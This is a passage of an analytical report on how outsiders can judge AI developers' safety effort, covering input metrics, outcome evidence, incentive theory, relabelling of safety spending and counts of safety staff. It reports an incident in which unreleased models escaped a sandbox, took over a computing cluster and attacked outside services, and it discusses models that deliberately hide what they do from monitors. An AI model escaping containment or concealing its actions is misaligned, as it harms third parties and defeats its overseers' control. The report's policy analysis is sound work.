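# Input Metrics and Outcome Evidence for Judging AI Developers' Safety Effort

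## From resources to reduced risk: what is being measured

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. All four employ people to work on safety, which means preventing the models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers didn't intend. Legislators, customers and the public want to know how seriously a company takes this work and whether it is succeeding, but almost all of them have to judge from outside the company.

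People judging an AI developer's safety effort can use input metrics, which measure the money, staff or computing power that go into safety work. They can also look for outcome evidence, which is evidence that risk or harm has fallen or is acceptably low. Several steps lie between the resources and the reduced risk, and something can go wrong at each of them.

### The four links

People who evaluate charities and aid projects have long had to deal with the gap between money spent and good done, and their vocabulary carries over well. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), which the American charity wrote for the community projects it funds, sets out a programme as a chain. Inputs are the money, people and equipment at hand. Activities are what the programme does with them. Outputs are the direct products of the activities. Outcomes are the changes that follow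 in people's behaviour, knowledge or circumstances. (The foundation adds a fifth link, impact, for changes in whole communities after seven to ten years. Here "outcomes" covers both.)

The chain is a series of if-then steps. If a programme has the inputs, it can carry out the activities. If it carries them out, it will, in the foundation's wording, "hopefully" deliver the products it intended, and if it delivers them, the participants will benefit. The foundation illustrates this with a family that wants to fly from Charleston to Des Moines to see relatives over the school holidays. The inputs are flight schedules and frequent-flyer options, the activity is booking, the product is the tickets, and the outcome is that the family enjoys the vacation, which having tickets doesn't guarantee.

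The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard reference for aid agencies, describes outputs as "within the control of the implementing team" and outcomes as the effects of those outputs. This is the most important distinction in the chain from resources to reduced risk, because a company can usually increase its outputs by hiring or working longer hours, but outcomes also depend on people it does not employ.

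Suppose an AI developer wants to stop its model from helping people with nerve agents. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the inputs are ten engineers for six months and 50,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that AI models run on.) The engineers' activities are collecting dangerous requests, training a smaller model to recognise them, and holding testing sessions in which colleagues try to get dangerous requests past it. The outputs are a filter that sits in front of the main model and a paper that describes it. It is still unknown whether successful misuse will fall.

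Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse a model and 20 percent of them get a useful answer, so 200 succeed. A filter cuts the success rate to 2 percent, and successes drop to 20. Then more people learn that the model is good at chemistry, attempts rise to 10,000, and successes return to 200. Someone who tracks only the number of successes will conclude that the filter did nothing, although there would have been 2,000 without it. Now suppose instead that the filter never worked, but nine in ten of the people attempting misuse moved to a rival's model. Attempts drop to 100 and 20 succeed, the same number as with the working filter before attempts rose.

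Evaluators call the missing 2,000 the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. Attribution, in the OECD's sense, means linking an observed change to a particular cause after accounting for other influences. A related term, additionality, covers whatever would not have happened otherwise, and it applies to inputs as well as outcomes. Relabelling means counting as safety work what the company would have done for other reasons. For example, if the developer would have built the filter anyway because its business customers insisted on one, listing the ten engineers as safety staff raises the input metric without adding any safety effort.

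### Effort and safety

A developer's safety record doesn't necessarily show how hard it tried. A developer can try hard and fail because the problem is difficult, while one that does almost nothing can keep a clean record because its model is too weak to help a poisoner or because nobody has attacked it yet. Outsiders therefore need different evidence to judge whether a company is conscientious than to judge whether people are safe from its models, even if they call both questions "safety".

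Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how little can be inferred about a developer's safety effort from outcomes, or about outcomes from effort. In July, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a bad outcome, but it does not show how hard OpenAI had been trying, since the company already ran monitoring systems. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and tightened its research environments. These steps were a real and costly effort, but they do not establish that the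 next model will stay in its sandbox.

Each link in the chain bears on a different question:

| Link | Typical measures | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Budget, headcount, share of computing power | How much will the developer give up for safety? |
| Activities | Hours of adversarial testing, number of models tested before release | What do people do with the resources? |
| Outputs | Filters, papers, test reports | Does the work yield anything usable? |
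| Outcomes | Successful misuse, incidents, assessed risk | Are people safer than they would otherwise have been? |

A company that uses chip time for a safety experiment cannot sell that time to customers or use it to train its next model, so an accurate input metric is decent evidence of the company's priorities. OpenAI made an input commitment in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI. The bottom row lists "assessed risk" because the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so a reduction in them cannot be counted. A developer can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

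### Disclosure, verification and audit

The company usually produces these measures itself. Disclosure means that the company publishes a statement about itself, and verification means that somebody else checks whether the statement is true. In an audit, an independent party compares the company's practice with a standard and reports whether the practice meets it. The OECD distinguishes regularity audits, which test compliance with rules, from performance audits, which examine relevance, efficiency and effectiveness. It also distinguishes internal audits, done by a unit that reports to the organisation's management, from external ones.

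In the filter example, the developer discloses that 98 percent of the dangerous requests in its tests now fail. An outside laboratory verifies the claim by rerunning the test requests and getting the same result. Even if true, the claim could be weak evidence of the filter's effectiveness if every test request was in plain English and real attackers disguise theirs. An auditor would judge the filter against a standard that specified which disguises the tests must include and what share of requests must fail.

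The kind of audit matters too. If a rule required a developer to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, a regularity audit would check only whether it had done so, and could pass a company whose research produced nothing useful. In a performance audit, the auditor would have to assess what the research achieved, and would again face the difficulties of counterfactuals and attribution.

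OpenAI's September report is a good example of disclosure. The company wrote that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI gathered the data and chose the definitions. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its figures for agent use leave out some usage. The company is open about both points, and adds that easily measured indicators such as the volume of code are hard to interpret because nobody is sure how they relate to progress. An outsider with access to the logs could verify the 3.1 figure but could not audit it, because nobody has set a standard for how many agent-workdays there ought to be.

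### Why the question is live

That ratio is also why the subject has become urgent. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than people did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Their success rates also vary by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, the agents are expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers' agent costs at $23,000 a day.

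Agents can do safety research as well. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in performance, against 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. So a developer now has a large and growing pool of labour that it can assign to making models more capable or safer. It can reassign agents in an afternoon without outsiders noticing, whereas building a team of human safety researchers takes months and is partly visible from outside.

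Computing power can be reallocated almost as quickly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed new security restrictions on a model called Astra. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent within the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, and the total hardly changed. An outsider who saw only the Astra figure would have greatly overestimated how much OpenAI was slowing down.

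Outsiders do not normally see even that much. OpenAI's September report breaks down its agents' work by phase of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A training run that tests a safeguard and one that makes a model better at hacking both fall under "run". OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), groups its measures under inputs, process and outputs, which are close to the first three links of the chain. Its outputs are lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability. These measures are reasonable for a report about the speed of research, but they do not help a reader judge the state of safety.

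A company that tried to publish its split between safety and capability research would also have trouble drawing the line. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says a regulator would find the two very difficult to tell apart, partly because the company knows much more than the regulator and partly because most research is probably a mixture of both. It favours shares of computing power as one basis for early rules, but calls them imperfect proxies for the real goal of lower risk.

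How much the automation speeds up AI progress overall is less clear. The Institute for Progress compares Anthropic's own benchmarks, on which the company's recent Mythos models began a steeper trend, with independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no speed-up as of August 2026. But the pace already makes it difficult to wait for outcomes. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation allows one to three years for short-term outcomes to appear, while OpenAI's share of unaided two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The developer might well have replaced a model by the time such evidence about it arrived.

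On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy carries 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The count passed 1,200 the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and stood at 1,324 when Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down rather than a slowdown itself. They said competitive pressure would keep any company or country from slowing down alone.

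The Institute for Progress found that the statement offered little justification and that the word "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies. But it agreed that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure how quickly companies are automating their research. A government that wants to enforce pacing, under any definition, will have to choose a number and attach consequences to it.

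### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Suppose a bus company pays its drivers a bonus for punctuality. Some of them start driving past crowded stops, because letting passengers on takes time. The buses run on time, but passengers are left waiting. Verifying the punctuality figures would not reveal the problem, because they are accurate.

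The same could happen to the developer with the filter. If a regulator rewards it for stopping a high share of the requests on a published list, the easiest way to improve is to train the filter on that list. The share then rises from 98 to 99.9 percent, but a poisoner who words his request differently still gets an answer. If the regulator rewards GPU-hours instead, the developer can run larger experiments than it needs.

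## Why measures of effort and measures of results fail in different ways

The over-trained filter and the padded experiments are examples of a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent to do something but cannot see how hard the agent is trying. Here the principal is a regulator acting for the public, and the agent is the developer. Economists developed the theory to study employees, sharecroppers and people with insurance, and it explains fairly precisely how a measure of effort goes wrong. Measures of results fail mainly because the results that matter most hardly ever happen, so there is almost nothing to count.

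### When a measure is worth using

According to *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), a principal who already sees the result should use an extra signal if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what the result provides. This is now known as the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal that meets this condition can make a contract better for both sides, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

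In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine also contains a part he can't do anything about. An owner who knows only how long the machine ran will sometimes punish the repairman for bad luck. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the failed part was the one outside his control, and the owner can get the same effort from him for less money.

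Let a be the effort, x the result and y the extra signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y factors as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a). Effort then appears only in h, which does not depend on y, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about a from y.

A strong argument for input metrics in AI is that outsiders learn so little from results. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any month and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. The careful developer then has a 99 percent chance of a month without a disaster, and the careless one has a 98 percent chance, so a clean month should raise an outsider's odds that the developer is careful by about 1 percent. A clean year raises them by 13 percent. Honest figures on staff or testing could easily be more informative.

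The principal doesn't have to monitor constantly either. Holmstrom shows that signals remain informative if the principal collects them at random, or only after a bad result. If the signal is precise and the penalties are heavy enough, even a tiny chance of a check is sufficient. Checking only after a bad result is no use when that result is a catastrophe, but an auditor could inspect a random tenth of a developer's computing jobs.

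Economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result in the study of hidden effort, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, and it has influenced regulation as well as pay. But Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may not help if the principal has decided in advance to use only simple contracts, such as step functions, which pay one amount below a threshold and another above it. Many laws work this way, since a company either complies or doesn't. In addition, the agent in Holmstrom's model chooses only how much effort to make, while a developer also chooses what kind of effort to make.

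### Rewarding the measurable task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill whatever was on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and passed answers from the statewide tests to her geography classes to improve her own rating.)

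In the clearest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a homeowner hires a builder. The owner can easily measure punctuality, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder has a limited amount of attention, which he can divide freely between speed and detail, and he is willing to work up to a point for a flat fee. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the owner. If the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, only time spent on speed earns the builder more, so he puts all his attention into speed and the job is worthless. With a flat fee, he has no reason to prefer speed or detail, so he follows the owner's instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus in this setting is zero.

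For a developer, speed could be GPU-hours spent on safety, and detail could be the thought that determines whether the experiments are useful. The result is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions. In the general model, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when doing more of one task makes the other easier. Safety research could well work like this, since a researcher with more chips can try out more ideas. When the tasks compete, the best reward for the measured task shrinks and can become negative.

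The flat fee also works only because the builder will do some honest work without a bonus. A developer that cares nothing for safety would take the fee and do nothing. Chaigneau (2026) applies this point to hiring in a theory that firms do best when they choose managers who already care about whatever is poorly measured, then offer strong rewards for what is measured well. He uses the theory to explain why companies with environmental and social commitments often tie little of their executives' pay to those commitments but hire chief executives who believe in them. On this theory, the convictions of a developer's leaders are relevant evidence, though outsiders have few ways to check them.

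A principal who cannot reward a task can still make competing activities less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that an employer will restrict private business during office hours more tightly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already motivates the salesperson to work. A regulator that limited how quickly companies could train new models would be using the same method, since staff would have fewer tasks competing with safety work for their time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, it can also help to split up jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a colleague, and offering strong rewards only to the first worker.

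Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which could employ their own salespeople or use independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how difficult managers thought it was to measure individual sales. This supports the theory of how firms organise themselves, but it doesn't directly test whether a badly chosen bonus lowers quality.

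### A worked example of relabelling

The builder neglects the real work, but a developer might continue its safety work while inflating the count. Feltham and Xie (1994) and Baker (2000) analysed measures that also respond to actions the principal doesn't value, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a compact version of the model.

Let e₁ be the amount of real safety work and e₂ the amount of relabelling. The regulator sees only the total, P = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂, where g₁ and g₂ are how much a unit of each activity adds to the measure. It pays the developer b for each unit of P. The developer's costs are c₁e₁²/2 and c₂e₂²/2, which are squared because each unit is harder than the last. The first project to be relabelled is already close to safety work, but later ones are harder to present that way.

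One more unit of activity i earns the developer b·gᵢ and costs it cᵢ·eᵢ, so the developer increases each activity until these are equal, at eᵢ = b·gᵢ/cᵢ. Suppose real safety work (activity 1) and relabelling (activity 2) count equally, so g₁ = g₂ = 1, and relabelling costs a quarter as much, so c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.25. Then e₁ = b and e₂ = 4b, and relabelling makes up 80 percent of the response. Raising the reward b doesn't change that share, because both activities grow in proportion to b.

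The regulator's best choice of b depends on what the two activities are worth. If they contribute f₁ and f₂ to the real goal and cost the same, the best rate in Gibbons's model is b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²). This equals the length of the vector f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them, so the rate falls towards zero as the measure becomes less aligned with the goal. With unequal costs, each term is divided by its own c. If real safety work is worth 1 per unit and relabelling is worth nothing, b* = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

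The table compares four situations. The net benefit is the value of the real work minus the developer's costs. It excludes the payment because the payment only moves money from one party to the other.

| Situation | Reward b | Real work e₁ | Relabelling e₂ | Measured P | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling impossible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Relabelling cheap, same reward | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1.5 |
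| Relabelling cheap, best reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Auditor rejects half, best reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

If the regulator keeps paying the rate that would be right for an accurate measure, P rises fivefold and the scheme leaves society worse off. Cutting the rate to limit the damage also eliminates four-fifths of the real work. In three of the four rows, P equals exactly 1 although real safety work ranges from 0.2 to 1, so an outsider who saw only P could not tell those rows apart.

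In the last row, an auditor throws out half of the relabelled work (g₂ = 0.5). This reduces its contribution to P by three-quarters at any given reward, because the developer does half as much relabelling when it earns half as much, and only half of that work counts. The example is still fairly generous because it assumes that the two activities have separate costs, which, as Gibbons points out, rules out competition for the agent's attention. If the same people do both, real safety work will fall as relabelling rises.

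Gibbons, following Baker, explains why it is a mistake to judge a measure by how closely it has tracked the goal in the past. A division's earnings and the company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager paid on earnings will still neglect the long term. Likewise, a developer's safety budget and its real safety work might rise together for years only because revenue is growing.

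Companies have made many mistakes of this sort. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Heinz gave division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services. Thresholds also give people no reason to do more once they have met them. A developer that had to spend a minimum number of GPU-hours on safety each year could meet the requirement by running some very large experiments in December and then stop.

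Incentive pay can work very well when the measure covers nearly the whole job. Gibbons cites a company that installs windshields, where output rose after it moved from salaries to piece rates. When jobs are harder to measure, firms often rely on judgement. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Courts can't enforce that kind of agreement, so each side has to value its reputation enough to honour it.

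### Results too rare to count

According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, firms tend to assign tasks and monitor inputs when work is predictable, and to delegate and pay for output when it is uncertain. Frontier AI research is extremely uncertain, which would seem to favour paying developers for results, but the result regulators care about most is the absence of a catastrophe.

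Suppose the chance of a disaster is p every month and the months are independent. The chance of n months in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95 percent upper bound on p at the value for which this chance is 5 percent, since a larger p would make such a record even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

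After a clean year the bound is therefore about 25 percent a month (22 percent without the approximation). The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent a month as an example of a risk ceiling, and getting the bound below that takes about 300 clean months, or 25 years. Reaching the aviation standard for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, takes three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. Yet a developer that ran a 5 percent risk every month would still have a 54 percent chance of avoiding a disaster in its first year.

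Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did this kind of calculation at NASA for systems such as flight controls. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than the aviation figure above. If one copy is tested, the first failure is expected after ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies shortens the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure is too few for a good estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that testing could not establish such figures. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood heard the one-in-a-billion figure in Airbus's sales talk about its computerised flight controls, and began asking how the company had turned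 a requirement into "a claimed fact".

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers in testing because they can run a great many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in 125 days. Butler and Finelli accept that tests can establish extreme reliability for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but is quick to test. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take only 16 days. So a developer can put a tight bound on how often its model answers a certain kind of dangerous request, provided the test requests resemble real ones.

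Nobody can do the same for the chance that a company loses control of its systems next month. Each company goes through each month only once, usually with different models from the month before. Butler and Finelli note that estimating a failure probability takes even more testing when it changes over time. And if the failure is irreversible, even a perfect measurement would come too late, which is why the AI Futures Project wants forward-looking risk assessments.

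Some numbers are still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that where they can, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Strigini argues that writing out the probabilities in a formal argument can show that a claim is outlandish, but can also lead engineers to a more modest claim and the evidence they would need to support it.

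### Learning from milder events

Serious accidents often have milder versions that happen more frequently. For example, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe. If a developer had twenty such escapes a month, outsiders could see within a few months whether they were becoming rarer. By Holmstrom's principle, this would be well worth knowing, since the number of escapes surely provides some information about the developer's effort.

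Estimating the risk of disaster from the number of escapes is much harder. After a year with 240 escapes and no disasters, the upper bound on the chance that an escape turns into a disaster is 3/240, or 1.25 percent. At twenty escapes a month, the upper bound on the monthly risk is 20 × 1.25, or 25 percent. This is the same bound the developer would get without counting escapes, because the number of escapes cancels out. To lower the bound, the developer needs independent knowledge of how an escape becomes a disaster.

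Such knowledge can come from examining the barriers that would have to fail. If two monitoring systems each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But if the second system misses a tenth of whatever gets past the first, both will miss one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times worse. Engineers of aircraft software hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could justify this assumption at the levels of reliability required.

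Extrapolating from frequent failures doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent per input to under 0.1 percent as researchers removed bugs. They fitted a trend line and extended it to the reliability a flight control system would need. On that trend, the researchers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

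Even this assumes that the trend continues, and it may not if the rare failures have different causes. Suppose most escapes happen because models are clumsily chasing a high score, while the real danger is a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Engineers could cut the monthly count from twenty to two by eliminating the clumsy escapes, without affecting that danger.

### Harm larger than the company

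A government could also let the developer choose its precautions and make it pay for any harm afterwards. Officials would not have to measure effort or estimate risk in advance, but this approach depends on the developer being able to pay. Steven Shavell (1984) explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so if the possible harm exceeds its assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

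Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. It could halve the risk for $2 billion a year. The precaution is worth $50 billion a year to everybody else (0.5 percent of $10 trillion), but it saves the developer only $0.5 billion in expected damages (0.5 percent of $100 billion), so the developer won't take it. A rule that requires the precaution in advance avoids this problem. The limit on assets also weakens the case for rare random checks, which rely on heavy penalties.

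Compulsory insurance would add to the money available to cover losses, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Insurance also brings back the problem of hidden effort, because a fully insured company has little financial reason to be careful. Holmstrom showed that when effort is hidden, the best policy leaves the policyholder to pay part of the loss.

Shavell also argued that the case for regulation is stronger when those responsible for harm are likely to escape being sued, for instance because nobody can trace the damage to them. The case for liability is stronger when companies know much more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them, because liability lets companies choose their own precautions. The possible harm from frontier AI is far larger than any company's assets, which favors regulation, but developers know much more than the government, which favors liability.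 A regulator that sets precautions in advance also has to check that developers are taking them, and if it does so by counting hours or chips, it will have to deal with relabelling.

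## Spending and headcount

Money and staff are the simplest inputs to count. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Checking whether a developer meets this target requires deciding which spending counts as safety and which as research, and accountants could reach figures that differ by a factor of ten.

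### One set of accounts, ten answers

A safety budget share is safety spending divided by total spending over the same period, normally a financial year. Safety spending clearly includes safety researchers' pay (with any company shares they receive), the computing power they use, and outside testers' fees. Total spending could mean everything the company spends or only its research spending, which is the basis for the one-third target.

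Larch, a hypothetical developer, spends $10 billion in a year. It spends $5 billion on research ($4 billion on computing power and $1 billion on pay), $3 billion on cloud computing to serve its customers, and $2 billion on everything else. Its safety researchers account for $200 million of the research budget ($60 million in pay and $140 million in computing power). Larch also has four costs outside the research budget that have some connection to safety. The table adds them one at a time.

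| What Larch counts as safety | Running total | Share of all spending | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $200 million | 2% | 4% |
| Plus cloud costs of filtering customers' requests ($250 million) | $450 million | 4.5% | 9% |
| Plus content moderation ($150 million) | $600 million | 6% | 12% |
| Plus security ($300 million) | $900 million | 9% | 18% |
| Plus legal compliance ($100 million) | $1 billion | 10% | 20% |

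Larch could publish any of these ten figures without falsifying its books. The 20 percent figure is the least defensible because it includes spending on filters and lawyers in the numerator but leaves the budgets that spending comes from out of the denominator. If Larch also moved the $2.5 billion training run for its main model from research to product development, its research spending would halve and the share would rise to 40 percent, well above the target.

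Larch could reasonably count all four extra items as safety spending. Security protects the public because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, but a company with no interest in safety would still guard its trade secrets. The lawyers may spend one day reporting a safety incident and the rest of the week fighting a copyright suit. Outsiders can't tell how much of this money Larch would have spent without any interest in safety, and its own managers may not know.

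The choice of period matters because these companies grow so fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and the same expense was $2.334 billion a year earlier. Over that year, the ratio of safety spending to this expense would have fallen by about three quarters if the safety budget had stayed the same in dollars, and by about half if it had doubled. A company can avoid this problem by measuring against a fixed past amount, as OpenAI did when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023.

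### What companies disclose

Published breakdowns of AI companies' spending are too coarse to show how much goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies* (2026) sorts the costs of three developers into computing for research, computing for serving customers, staff, and other, with no separate line for safety. Of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch attributes $4.1 billion to research computing and $2.7 billion to serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else, which Epoch couldn't separate. Epoch calls these estimates somewhat speculative because they rely on press reports of the company's projections.

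The other two developers, MiniMax and Z.ai of China, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Research computing made up 45 percent of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59 percent of Z.ai's in the first half. If these companies run safety experiments, those percentages probably include the cost.

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before a public share sale. The cover mentions the company's commitment to AI safety. EconoTimes's account of the filing gives a single figure for computing and infrastructure and none for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists ten main takeaways, none of which is a safety budget.

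Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the concern here is that a company will understate its safety spending, whereas the usual worry is that it will inflate the figure by relabelling other work. Investors tend to see safety spending as a cost, so a company selling shares has a reason to make the figure look small, though it also has a reason to make it look large to a regulator.

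### Counting people

Headcount seems easier to track. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI research is being automated and how well people can oversee it. They rate headcount and the distribution of computing power as "relatively straightforward" for companies to track, since personnel departments already keep staff records and companies probably track computing power closely to control costs. They would count researchers by team and seniority, and leave out legal, marketing and operations staff and anyone who builds products on top of existing models.

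However, they chose these measures to track automation, and safety effort is harder to measure from the same records. Personnel records list an engineer's team but not how much of her week she spends on safety. Chan and colleagues divide computing power into training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and serving customers, so a developer could report every figure they ask for without revealing its safety share. They also consider such figures highly sensitive, and suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could not be used to judge a single company.

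Most public counts of safety staff come from outsiders and former employees. The best known is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety, meaning the safety of future systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left in August. These figures come from one critic. OpenAI defended its safety record in response but did not give its own count.

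Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. He said some of the team's remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Counting researchers by team name would therefore have shown a steeper fall than he found.

Later figures are inconsistent with his and with each other. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put technical safety staff in September 2025 at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. The estimates were based on the organisations' websites, and one commenter objected that this method misses people who do safety work without the label. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that xAI had two or three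 people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals.

OpenAI may have had 15 safety staff in 2025 or several times as many, depending on which jobs count as safety work. xAI's two or three is very few under any definition, so crude counts can at least identify the extremes.

They can also show that a budget claim is implausible. A third of Anthropic's research spending in 2025 would have been at least $1.4 billion, based on Epoch's figure for research computing alone. Forty safety researchers at, say, $1 million each would account for only $40 million. Either the count was much too low, or Anthropic spent well under a third on safety, or each researcher used more than $30 million of computing power that year.

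### Raising the number without doing the work

Larch has 1,500 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and its managers would like to report 200. The easiest way is to rename a team. If the hundred engineers who reduce factual errors in the company's chatbot become the Trustworthy AI group, the safety share doubles to 13 percent. Larch would have employed these engineers anyway, because customers pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. But an auditor would struggle to justify excluding them from the safety count, since a wrong answer about medication can hurt someone.

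Larch could also replace ten senior safety researchers who cost $1.5 million each with fifty graduates at $300,000. It would then have forty more safety staff for the same money, but would probably know less about how to use them. Giving the ten seniors a large pay rise instead would increase safety's share of the budget without adding any work. Someone who has both the budget and the headcount can calculate the cost per person and notice either trick, which is a good reason to ask for both.

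Extra staff may also lack the computing power they need. Larch's safety researchers have $1.4 million of computing power each, while its other researchers have about $2.8 million. If Larch doubles its safety staff by hiring another hundred researchers but gives the group no more chips, each will have $0.7 million, and the group won't be able to run any more experiments than before.

The authority of safety staff is harder to measure. At X, the social network where people use xAI's chatbot Grok, safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The teams had trouble even finding out which xAI team to contact. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim, who claims that xAI dismissed him in September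 2025 after he complained repeatedly and shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. A headcount includes safety staff even if nobody acts on their warnings. It would help to know who at a company can delay a release, and when they last did.

### When agents do the work

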